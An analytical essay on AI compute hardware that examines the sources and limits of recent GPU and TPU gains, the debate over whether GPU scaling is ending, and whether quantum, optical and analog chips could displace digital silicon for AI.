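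Google has shortened its TPU schedule further, to six months. Lin (2026), in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*, attributes the change to rising demand. Google said that Ironwood, the TPU it released in November 2025, was more than four times as fast per chip as its predecessor. Newer designs also reach customers quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of chips rose by only about 65%, so the average chip shipped became about 20% more powerful in three months.

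A shorter release cycle does not guarantee faster progress. Three improvements of 25%, released six months apart, yield about the same total gain as one doubling every 18 months. But frequent releases give rivals less time to compete against an outdated product.

### Where the recent gains came from

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential trends to the specifications of 102 Nvidia GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.3 years and memory bandwidth every 2.7 years. Launch prices doubled every 3.4 years and power consumption every 8.5 years. The speed and bandwidth figures are peaks that real programs rarely reach, but they can be compared across the whole period.

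Much of the growth in 16-bit speed came from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. These units multiply small matrices in a single operation. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which is 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Together with hardware support for 16-bit numbers, introduced a year earlier, tensor cores raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Nvidia can enlarge these units, but the gain from introducing them won't recur.

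The step from the H100 of 2022 to the B300 of 2025 shows what replaced that source of growth. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a B300 performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones, seven times as many. Nvidia also measured a sevenfold speedup in matrix multiplication. The gain divides into three factors:

$$2\ \text{(dies)}\times 3.1\ \text{(4-bit instead of 8-bit)}\times 1.14\ \text{(everything else)}\approx 7$$

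Most of the B300's speed advantage over the H100 comes from having two dies instead of one and from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, which makes its arithmetic 3.1 times as fast. At the same precision, each B300 die is only about 14% faster than the H100's after three years. TSMC made both chips on versions of the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors contributed little. Rubin moves to a newer process and should gain more from them.

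Lower precision is the least repeatable of these gains. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Nvidia's format makes this workable by giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1 to this format kept its accuracy within about 1% of the 8-bit version on reasoning and knowledge tests, and puts the speedup over 8-bit numbers at 1.9 times for training a large model and 3 times for peak inference. In principle, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits (four values) and then 1 bit (two values), and models would probably need more parameters to make up for the lost detail.

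Nvidia has also freed up chip space by removing circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations often require. The 64-bit speed of its chips peaked with the H100 and has fallen since, and few of these circuits are left to remove.

| Source of gain | Recent example | Can Nvidia repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | Rubin's newer manufacturing process | Yes, but each step is slow and expensive |
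| Lower precision | 8-bit to 4-bit numbers | At most twice, with a growing loss of accuracy |
| Larger packages | One die in the H100, two in the B300 | Yes, but cost and power rise too |
| Faster memory | 3.35 trillion bytes per second in the H100, 8 trillion in the B300 | Yes, with each new generation of memory |
| More links | 8 GPUs in a standard H100 server, 72 in a Blackwell rack | Yes, but the benefit shrinks once a model fits comfortably |
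| Removing unneeded functions | Less 64-bit arithmetic | Hardly |

### How close are chips to physical limits?

Smaller transistors help less than they once did because engineers can no longer lower the voltage much. The energy needed to switch a transistor grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would cut it by about half. Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers reduced the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and a chip could do more work on the same power. But a transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the switching threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage by up to ten times. Faster chips have therefore come to use more power, from 171 watts for Nvidia's first data-centre GPU in 2007 to 1,100 for the B300.

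Chips have also reached the largest size that standard manufacturing equipment can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimetres, so Nvidia now joins two dies in one package. Smaller dies can be cheaper because a defect spoils less silicon, but the connections between them use energy and take up space.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most computation that today's kind of chip could ever do per unit of energy. Such a chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, and it loses some through leakage. For each of these three, they estimated the minimum energy per operation, using data on real hardware and Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit must release at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Real circuits need far more, partly because a signal that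 weak would be lost in thermal noise.

The paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. A B300 at peak speed performs about 1.3×10¹³ operations per joule, so by its specifications the limit is about 370 times higher. This gap is larger than the paper's, even though the B300 is newer, probably because the two comparisons convert between number formats differently.

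How soon chips could become 370 times more efficient depends on which trend continues. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.6 years among the fastest GPUs. At that pace, a 370-fold gain would take about 13 years, but the trend includes the introduction of tensor cores. From the H100 to the B300, 8-bit operations per joule rose by only 45% in three years, a pace at which the same gain would take nearly 50 years. Progress could therefore slow long before chips reach physical limits, because engineers run out of affordable ways to improve them.

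### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends mainly on the wire's length and voltage. Shrinking a multiplier shortens the wires inside it, but a number stored in a separate memory chip still has to travel millimetres or centimetres. So as transistors get smaller, the energy needed for arithmetic falls much faster than the energy needed to move data.

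Reading a 4-bit number from high-bandwidth memory now takes about 200 times as much energy as performing an operation on it. At peak speed, a B300 uses about 0.08 picojoules per 4-bit operation, counting all of the chip's power. Reading from memory takes roughly 4 picojoules per bit, or about 16 for a 4-bit number. The chip therefore has to use each number about 200 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as fetching it.

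Reading data from memory takes time as well as energy, and arithmetic has sped up more than memory has. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the number of 16-bit operations Nvidia's fastest GPUs can do in the time they take to read one byte has grown 30% a year, or about 14-fold in a decade. Programs that reuse data too little have sped up only as much as memory has.

AI agents make the shortage of high-bandwidth memory worse. An agent that works on a task for hours accumulates a lot of text, and the chip stores intermediate results for all of it. SemiAnalysis notes that these results can overflow high-bandwidth memory and have to move to slower memory or disk. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) still treat the supply of high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in making AI chips.

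### Dettmers and Fu on whether GPUs are finished

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University known for making models run on low-precision numbers, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He says that nearly all of a modern chip's area already goes to memory, so adding more arithmetic units would be easy but useless, because the memory couldn't supply them with data.

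Dettmers thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked in about 2018. Since then, he says, Nvidia has relied on one-time improvements: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that fetches data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. His research on number formats suggests that going below 4 bits means trading speed against memory. He grants that better memory and packaging will still help, and that engineers can improve how whole racks work together, but he expected the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

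This would matter a lot for AI progress because each step in a model's ability has tended to require several times as much computing. If each step takes ten times as much and computing becomes ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If the price stays flat instead, a $1 billion step is followed by a $10 billion step and then a $100 billion step. Dettmers estimated that this kind of scaling could continue for one or two more years.

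Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU code at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers are far from making full use of the chips they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu added that 2025's models had been trained on older hardware, so they were a poor guide to what the newest chips could do.

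The headroom Fu identifies is real but limited. A training run at 20% of peak can become at most five times as fast on the same chips, and a doubling is more realistic because no large program runs at full speed all the time. Low utilization in inference also leaves less room for improvement than it suggests, because a chip that is waiting for memory would leave most of its arithmetic units idle even with perfect software. Developers can reduce the waiting by storing weights in fewer bits or serving more users together, but this partly uses up the same one-off gains that Dettmers lists.

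The two arguments are therefore largely compatible. Dettmers mostly describes how fast the chip can get, and Fu how much of that speed developers use. Their January debate on the MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), also covered a future with more varied hardware. The episode's notes list TPUs, AMD's GPUs, Cerebras's chips and specialised inference chips as examples, all of which are digital silicon.

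### What happened next

Dettmers's claim about 2018 does not fit the price data. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Its measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits used to store each value, so doubling the speed by halving the precision does not count as a gain. By the same measure, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Tensor cores, introduced between the two, account for roughly a factor of six, which leaves about a sixfold gain since their introduction.

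The same data also support Dettmers in that progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The trend may also slightly overstate how much the chips improved. A B300 gains more than the usual factor of two from switching to 4-bit numbers, so the trend probably still includes some gains from lower precision. Epoch AI also prices TPUs at what Google pays for them, which excludes the high margin that Nvidia's customers pay.

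The results for 2026 fit his forecast less well. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of that growth came from buying more chips, so the ratio of the two figures is a better measure of whether chips are improving. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that a unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

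However, the 77% figure mainly shows that newer systems are better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, thanks to their memory and links. Epoch AI built the underlying index to capture differences between chips, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. To confirm that developers had been wasting their existing chips, Fu would need evidence of the same chip doing more work with newer software.

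A second test, AgentPerf from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result. It replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. Nvidia reports that its GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a server from the H100's generation. Peak arithmetic per watt, including the switch to 4-bit numbers, rose only about 4.5-fold between the H100 and the B300, so the remaining factor of about four has to come from memory, software and the links between chips. The test may exaggerate the difference, because an older server that narrowly misses the required speed counts as supporting far fewer agents, but the improvement over about three years still seems meaningful.

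AI progress also did not level off in 2026, though Dettmers had suggested it might. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set a record on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability and scored above the trend. This is only indirect evidence about chips, since better training methods also make models more capable.

Dettmers was right that many gains can be made only once, but he concluded too early that they were used up. The date he gave for the end of rack-level improvements is still a year away, and Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra relies heavily on larger racks. A slowdown after 2027 is quite possible, and it would help rival paradigms by making their advantages last longer. There is also plenty of demand for them to meet, since Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity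 to supply it.

### How the incumbent absorbs rival ideas

Today's platform can also improve by adopting the best parts of competing technologies, and the clearest example is using light to carry data. Copper wires carry very fast signals only a metre or two, which makes it hard to connect hundreds of GPUs. Optical fibre can carry them across a data centre with little loss. Most networks convert electrical signals to light in a plug at the edge of each switch. Co-packaged optics, which Nvidia announced for its switches in March 2025, puts the converter next to the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels a shorter distance and wastes less power.

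These switches are now in use. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* links to a report that the first one has reached the cloud company Lambda and saves 3 kilowatts per rack. The GPUs in a rack of 72 B300s draw about 79 kilowatts, so the saving would be just under 4% of their power. The gain is modest, but Nvidia gets it without changing how the GPUs calculate or what software they run. Low-energy communication is therefore a weaker reason to buy an optical computer than it was before.

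In December 2025 Nvidia also licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs inference chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq's chips are digital silicon, but they reduce the time and energy spent moving data by keeping a model's weights in fast memory on the chip itself. This memory is small, however. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need more than 300 chips for its weights alone. Nvidia can combine such chips with GPUs and use each for the work it does best, while Groq, on its own, had to persuade customers to adopt a new system.

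Quantum computing has produced parts that could also be useful in GPU systems. PsiQuantum, which is developing a quantum computer that works with light, needs very fast optical switches to direct single photons, and it has proposed using its switch in GPU networks too. Selling the switch could bring in money and manufacturing experience long before a large quantum computer is ready. The switch would also improve the efficiency of GPU systems, which a quantum computer might one day compete with.

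## Could quantum computers speed up AI?

Quantum computers are unlikely to speed up the training or running of AI models within the next decade. They can solve some problems in far fewer steps than a digital computer, but each step is so slow and expensive that they usually outperform digital computers only on enormous problems. The reduction in steps is much larger for a few special problems, but training today's language models is not known to be one of them. Quantum computers could still help AI indirectly by simulating molecules and materials.

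### What a quantum speedup is

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring the qubits gives only one of those strings, at random, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out before measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problems.

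The speedup from quantum computing varies a lot from problem to problem. To find one item in an unsorted list of a million, a digital computer may have to check every entry. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, takes about a thousand steps, the square root of a million. Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, has a far greater advantage over known digital methods, and that advantage grows rapidly as the numbers get longer.

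Qubits are also error-prone. Typical error rates are 0.1–1% per operation, so a calculation with thousands of steps will usually go wrong. Error correction spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly, which takes extra hardware and time.

### A ten-trillion-fold slowdown

Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimated how large a problem must be before a quantum computer solves it more cheaply than a GPU. They combined the number of steps each machine needs with the cost per step, then checked whether enough qubits would exist and whether the job would finish within a month. Their forecasts extrapolate trends in superconducting qubits, the type IBM and Google use.

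They first asked how much computing one dollar buys. IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor cost $1.60 per second to rent. Superconducting machines run at about 2 million cycles per second, and error correction would slow them about a hundredfold. Allowing for operations on several qubits at once, the researchers arrived at roughly 10⁵ error-corrected operations per dollar. At $3 an hour, a dollar also rents 1,200 H100s for one second, which can do about 10¹⁸ operations. The quantum computer is therefore about 10¹³ times, or ten trillion times, worse per operation. The paper divides this into three factors:

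$$10^3\ \text{(slower gates)}\times10^2\ \text{(error correction)}\times10^8\ \text{(GPU parallelism per dollar)}=10^{13}$$

The last factor is the least certain, because a prototype's rental price is weak evidence of what a mass-produced machine would cost. But the estimate favors quantum computers in other ways. It counts one quantum gate as equal to a floating-point operation, which takes a digital chip hundreds of gates or more. Falcon also has far too few qubits for serious error correction. By the paper's formula, a machine with a 0.1% error rate would need about 4,000 physical qubits for each highly reliable logical qubit.

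### How large must a problem be?

Suppose a digital computer needs x steps and a quantum computer needs only the square root of x. If each quantum step costs 10¹³ times as much, the two break even when

$$10^{13}\sqrt{x}=x,\quad\text{which gives}\quad x=10^{26}.$$

At that size, both computations would cost roughly $100 million. A hundred thousand H100s could finish in about six days. The quantum computer would need 10¹³ sequential steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 error-corrected steps per second.

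Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ steps with the usual digital method and about N² with a quantum method. This saves a factor of N, so N must reach 10¹³ to make up for the slowdown. The main matrices in Meta's large language model Llama 3 405B have N of about 16,000. At N = 10⁴, the quantum method would take about a billion times as long as the digital one. A matrix with N = 10¹³ would have 10²⁶ entries, and storing it at one byte per entry would fill the memory of over a thousand trillion H100s.

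| Task | Digital steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Size in AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search N options | N | √N | 10²⁶ | Hundreds, when tuning a model's settings |
| Multiply N-by-N matrices, usual method | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | About 10⁴ |
| Multiply them, best known digital method | N^2.25 | N² | 10⁵² | About 10⁴ |
| Analyse N data points with an exponential speedup | N | log N | About 5×10¹⁴ | About 10¹³ tokens |

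The third row reflects a recent result. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a partly machine-checked proof in November 2026 that the exponent for digital matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The proof implies that digital computers can never quite match the quantum exponent of 2, but the remaining quantum advantage is tiny. GPUs don't use the new method, so the N³ comparison is the practical one.

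All these sizes ignore constant factors, and the quantum method for multiplying matrices gives only approximate answers. Its running time is inversely proportional to the allowed error, so limiting the error to 1% makes it about a hundred times slower. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions, including constant factors from a thousandth to ten thousand, the quantum advantage for ordinary matrix multiplication still almost always came after 2050.

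### Getting data in and answers out

The exponential speedup in the last row of the table is much more promising. It would outweigh the slowdown on a dataset about 50 times the size of those used for language models, and those datasets have been growing quickly. One possible application is clustering, which developers use to find duplicates and choose training examples. The slowdown is no longer the main obstacle here, but the quantum computer also has to load the data.

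Reading N items one by one takes N steps, which cancels the exponential speedup. Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many items in superposition at once. In the leading design, a lookup takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. But the memory needs about N components, and correcting errors in all of them brings the total work back up to about N operations. Without error correction, the components must be extremely reliable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that QRAM may limit some algorithms to about 10¹² items, several hundred times too few for a quantum computer to match a classical one.

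Getting the answer out of a quantum computer is also hard. The best-known exponential speedup in this area, the HHL algorithm, solves systems of linear equations, but its output is a quantum state. Extracting all N numbers from that state takes about N repetitions, so the speedup remains only if the user needs a short summary of the solution, whereas a developer training a model needs every weight.

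HHL also works only on matrices where nearly all the entries are zero and small changes in the input don't greatly change the solution. The matrix must not reduce to a few underlying patterns either, because fast digital algorithms exist for that case. The weight matrices of language models generally have too few zeros to qualify.

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids the need for QRAM. The quantum computer receives one data sample at a time, uses it to rotate the quantum state slightly, and discards it. After enough samples, the rotations add up to a good approximation of a quantum lookup of the whole dataset. The researchers proved that a small quantum computer can then classify data or find its main direction of variation, while a digital computer would need exponentially more memory to do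 the same from a similar number of samples. In simulations with movie reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched digital methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

This is the strongest recent evidence for quantum machine learning on ordinary data, but the advantage is in memory rather than time. The quantum computer still has to take in about N samples. At 20,000 steps per second, reading 10¹³ tokens would take about 16 years, even at one step per token. Zhao and colleagues think parallel operation could shorten this considerably, but they acknowledge that a digital computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. AI companies can store their training data, so they have little reason to use a slower machine that avoids storing it. The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model.

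### Does the November 2026 proof rule out a speedup?

A proof announced in November 2026 sets a limit on quantum speedups, but it has little direct bearing on AI. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, used a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model to settle a question open since 2008. The result concerns yes-or-no questions about random data. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a concrete limit. If a quantum computer can answer such a question by looking at the data Q times, a digital computer can answer it for most inputs with at most about Q⁶ looks, ignoring constant factors. Ten quantum looks could therefore replace at most about a million digital ones.

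Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted. He was replying to some commentators who took the result to mean that quantum computing had no future. The theorem does not apply to Shor's algorithm, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern. It also does not affect simulations of physics and chemistry.

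Training data also isn't random, and training produces a model rather than a yes-or-no answer. Even where the theorem applies, it allows large speedups. An algorithm that reached the sixth-power limit would break even at about 4×10¹⁵ steps, only eight times as many as with an exponential speedup. The proof is therefore another reason to expect large speedups only on problems with special structure, but it doesn't show that AI lacks such problems.

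### The case for quantum AI

The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, are much more optimistic. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they predict that AI will have merged with quantum computing by its hundredth birthday, around 2050. They reason that the laws of physics determine which computations are possible, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. This may be true in the long run, but the argument leaves out cost, and a date near 2050 would be too late to matter on most of the shorter AI timelines.

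Their more specific argument is about training a network with n weights on n examples, going through the examples t times. By their estimate, digital training takes about t×n² steps. A quantum algorithm that Neven helped develop would take n steps to load the data and then only t×log n to train. For n = 10¹² and one pass, digital training would take about 10²⁴ steps and the quantum algorithm about 10¹². After the 10¹³-fold slowdown, the quantum computer would take ten times as long as the digital one. With a hundred passes it would take a tenth as long, because it loads the data only once.

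This speedup would be large enough to matter at realistic sizes, so slow hardware doesn't rule it out. But it depends on large-scale QRAM, which Spiropulu and Neven call "aspirational". It also applies only to certain very wide networks, and researchers have checked its conditions on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, rather than on language data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the method gives the trained network's answers but not its weights, so nobody could copy the trained network to an ordinary chip.

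Spiropulu and Neven also point out that researchers learned by trial and error that neural networks worked, and that the same could happen with networks made of quantum operations. Nobody can test these quantum networks at a useful size yet. This resembles the lock-in that Cowan modelled, in which too few trials leave the alternative's merits unknown.

Small-scale results are not encouraging, however. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmarking study that found little or no advantage for such networks. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantum networks flexible enough to be useful are often very hard to train, while those that train easily are often simple enough for a digital computer to simulate. This problem may persist at larger sizes.

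### What the companies plan to build

IBM (2026) plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years and to deliver Starling, a large error-corrected machine, in 2029. Starling should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. IBM is designing its next processor for 10,000 operations and plans to exceed 1,000 physical qubits in 2027, according to its November 2026 announcement. Google's published roadmap ends with a machine of about a million physical qubits. As of 2025, Quantinuum was aiming to deliver Apollo, a fully error-corrected machine, in 2029. Quantinuum uses trapped ions, which make fewer errors than superconducting qubits but are much slower.

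Starling would be a major advance, but it would still be far too small for AI's main workload. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 100 million quantum steps, so even if each step were a single operation, one multiplication would use up Starling's limit of 100 million operations. An H100 does the same multiplication in about two milliseconds. Starling would have enough logical qubits for the method of Zhao and colleagues, but it could take in at most 100 million samples before reaching its operation limit.

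These plans could also slip. According to IBM's October 2026 announcement, DARPA has admitted the company to a programme in which independent experts test whether a company can build an error-corrected machine. Passing would be good evidence about the hardware but would not show whether there are useful quantum algorithms for AI.

### Simulating molecules and materials

Quantum computers are much more promising for chemistry and physics. The number of amplitudes needed to describe interacting electrons grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so digital computers quickly become unable to simulate them exactly. A quantum computer can represent the electrons directly with qubits, and its input may be only a short description of a molecule, which avoids having to load a huge dataset.

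Spiropulu and Neven propose using these simulations to train ordinary AI models. For example, a quantum computer could calculate the forces in a few thousand molecules, and a neural network could learn to predict them for millions of others. Spiropulu and Neven also suggest using quantum computers to interpret magnetic resonance measurements of proteins, which could supply structures for models like AlphaFold. Google's team and researchers at Berkeley have demonstrated the magnetic resonance method on small organic molecules.

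Digital methods are improving too. In a December 2025 keynote, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers), the physicist John Preskill asked whether AI would displace quantum computing by learning to predict such systems without it. He thinks AI lacks training data for materials whose electrons interact strongly, so data from quantum simulations would probably help. But current machines can run only thousands of two-qubit operations, and he expects a wide range of applications to need billions or trillions. Starling would run at most a tenth of the operations those applications need.

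This indirect route is the most likely way for quantum computing to provide an important capability that digital silicon lacks. But better chemistry data would not by itself improve a language model. A new material could improve AI chips only after manufacturers learned to produce it and build it into their processes. Quantum simulation would affect when transformative AI arrives only if AI progress depended on a discovery that researchers could not make in time with laboratory experiments or digital models.

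### What would change the assessment?

Faster qubits alone would not make quantum computers competitive at matrix multiplication. Even if quantum gates ran a thousand times faster and error correction added no overhead, a slowdown of 10⁸ would remain, and a quantum computer would break even only on matrices about 10,000 times as wide as those in today's language models. Quantum operations would also have to become thousands of times cheaper or more parallel. Quantum computers that use light, such as the one PsiQuantum is developing, might be faster than superconducting ones, but Gundlach and colleagues lacked the data to assess them.

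A working QRAM would matter more. The important test is whether a lookup still needs few resources, including those for error correction, as the memory grows from thousands of items to billions. Speeding up AI would then also require an algorithm that trains a useful kind of network and returns a result developers can use, at a lower total cost than the best digital method. A quantum network that beat a well-tuned digital one on ordinary text or images, by a margin that grew with size, would also be strong evidence, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

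Better quantum algorithms could arrive suddenly. Preskill notes that in 2025 the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a common form of encryption fell from 20 million to under one million, mostly through better methods. AI systems now solve long-standing problems in the theory of computation, so they may find new quantum algorithms much faster than people did. They are also finding better digital algorithms, which make it harder for quantum computers to outperform digital ones.

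## Could optical and analog chips replace digital ones?

Optical and analog chips probably won't replace digital ones in large AI systems before the 2030s. Unlike quantum computers, they are good at multiplying matrices, so they could in principle run the models people already use. The multiplication itself can take very little energy, but the chips still have to convert signals between digital and analog form, and most designs also have to fetch weights from memory. These steps use up much of the energy saved. None of the main demonstrations so far has run a large language model on less total energy than a modern GPU.

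### Multiplying with resistors

In a common analog design, horizontal and vertical wires form a grid, with a programmable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores one weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies a voltage by a weight. The currents flowing into the same wire add up, by Kirchhoff's current law, which gives the sum of these products.

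Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the weights are 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The chip applies 0.1 volts to the top wire and 0.2 volts to the bottom one, and the four conductances are 5, 6, 7 and 8 microsiemens. The currents leaving the two columns, in microamperes, are

$$I_1=0.1\times5+0.2\times7=1.9,\qquad I_2=0.1\times6+0.2\times8=2.2.$$

Multiplying by ten gives 19 and 22, the same answer a digital chip would get.

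All the currents flow at once, so a grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in a single step. The weights also stay in the grid, which saves the energy of reading them from memory. A resistor can't have a negative conductance, so designers usually represent each weight with at least two resistors and subtract one current from the other.

### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical way to multiply represents numbers as brightness. Two lamps of brightness 1 and 2 shine onto a detector through filters that pass 50% and 70% of their light, so the detector receives 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9. A second detector, lit by the same lamps through filters that pass 60% and 80%, receives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft computer that multiplies this way, with tiny LEDs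 as the lamps and the pixels of a light modulator as the filters.

Other designs use interference, the way light waves reinforce or cancel each other when they meet. An interferometer mixes two beams, and an adjustable delay in one path controls the proportions. If the beams enter with amplitudes (wave heights) a and b, they leave with amplitudes

$$a'=a\cos\theta-b\sin\theta,\qquad b'=a\sin\theta+b\cos\theta,$$

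where the delay sets the angle θ. With cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6, inputs of 1 and 2 become −0.4 and 2.2. This is a multiplication by a two-by-two matrix, although a restricted one, because the total power of the beams cannot change. A mesh of interferometers, together with parts that dim individual beams, can multiply by any matrix up to an overall scale factor. It needs roughly N² interferometers for an N-by-N matrix. Ordinary detectors measure power, which is the square of the amplitude, so the chip also needs a reference beam to tell −0.4 from 0.4.

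Bandwidth is a more important advantage of optical computing than the speed of light. It is about 100,000 times larger for light than for electronics, and many colours can pass through the same part at the same time, each carrying a different number. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, rejects the popular explanation that optical computing is promising because light travels fast. McMahon expects that an optical computer will need to exploit several features like bandwidth together to beat electronics.

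### Noise, drift and size

A digital circuit restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small disturbances disappear. Analog circuits can't do this. In a grid of resistors, the chip cannot set each conductance exactly, and the conductance then drifts. IBM's analog chips use phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the mix of crystal and glass in a tiny cell. The cell's conductance falls roughly as $t^{-\nu}$, where $t$ is the time since programming. With a typical $\nu$ of 0.05, it falls by almost half between one minute and one year. The chip can correct for the average fall by scaling its outputs, but the cells drift at different rates, so some error remains.

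Light is unavoidably noisy because photons arrive at random. To measure brightness to one part in 256, which is 8 bits of precision, a detector needs to count about 256², or 65,000, photons. Each additional bit requires four times as many. Optical chips also need calibration because temperature changes alter how long light takes to pass through them.

McMahon says any analog computer has difficulty getting beyond about 10 bits of precision. Optical chips achieve fewer in practice. *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 6 bits and cites experiments that lost up to 15% in accuracy without proper compensation for the hardware's flaws.

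Optical parts are also large, because the light they guide has a wavelength of about a micrometre. By McMahon's figures, a flat optical chip can fit about a million components per square centimetre, compared with about ten billion transistors on an electronic one. The practical disadvantage is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because heat limits electronic processors to switching only a few percent of their transistors at a time.

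The start-up Lightmatter has built one of the largest optical processors. Each of its cores holds a 128-by-128 matrix and measures about 14 by 25 millimetres (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). The team says the design could grow to 512 by 512 on one die. At the present density, a core that size would cover about 5,600 square millimetres, more than six times the area that standard equipment can print in one exposure, so the parts and the circuits around them would have to shrink a lot.

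### What conversion costs

Most analog and optical chips handle only the multiplication. Digital circuits do the other steps in a neural network, such as rescaling values and setting negative values to zero. So the system must convert digital inputs to voltages or light before each multiplication and convert the results back afterwards.

The converters use much more energy as precision rises. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels the converter must tell apart, so the noise must be half as large. If random thermal noise is the limit, this takes four times the energy. At lower precision, where other circuits dominate, it takes closer to twice the energy. Going from 8 bits to 12 could therefore take 16 to 256 times as much energy per conversion.

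A large matrix spreads this cost. Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix takes N conversions on the way in and N on the way out, but N² multiplications. Tomich and colleagues assume that an input conversion costs 10 picojoules and an output conversion 3.17, so conversion adds about 13.2/N picojoules to each multiplication. They also assume that the multiplication, with its addition, costs 0.07 picojoules on a GPU and 0.04 in light. Ignoring memory, the optical chip uses less energy than the GPU when

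$$0.04+\frac{13.2}{N}<0.07,\quad\text{which gives}\quad N>440.$$

A 128-wide core would use 0.10 picojoules per multiplication on conversion alone, more than the GPU's total. The matrices in large language models are thousands of numbers wide, enough to fill a wider core. The difficulty is building an optical core that wide, or adding up the outputs of several cores before converting them.

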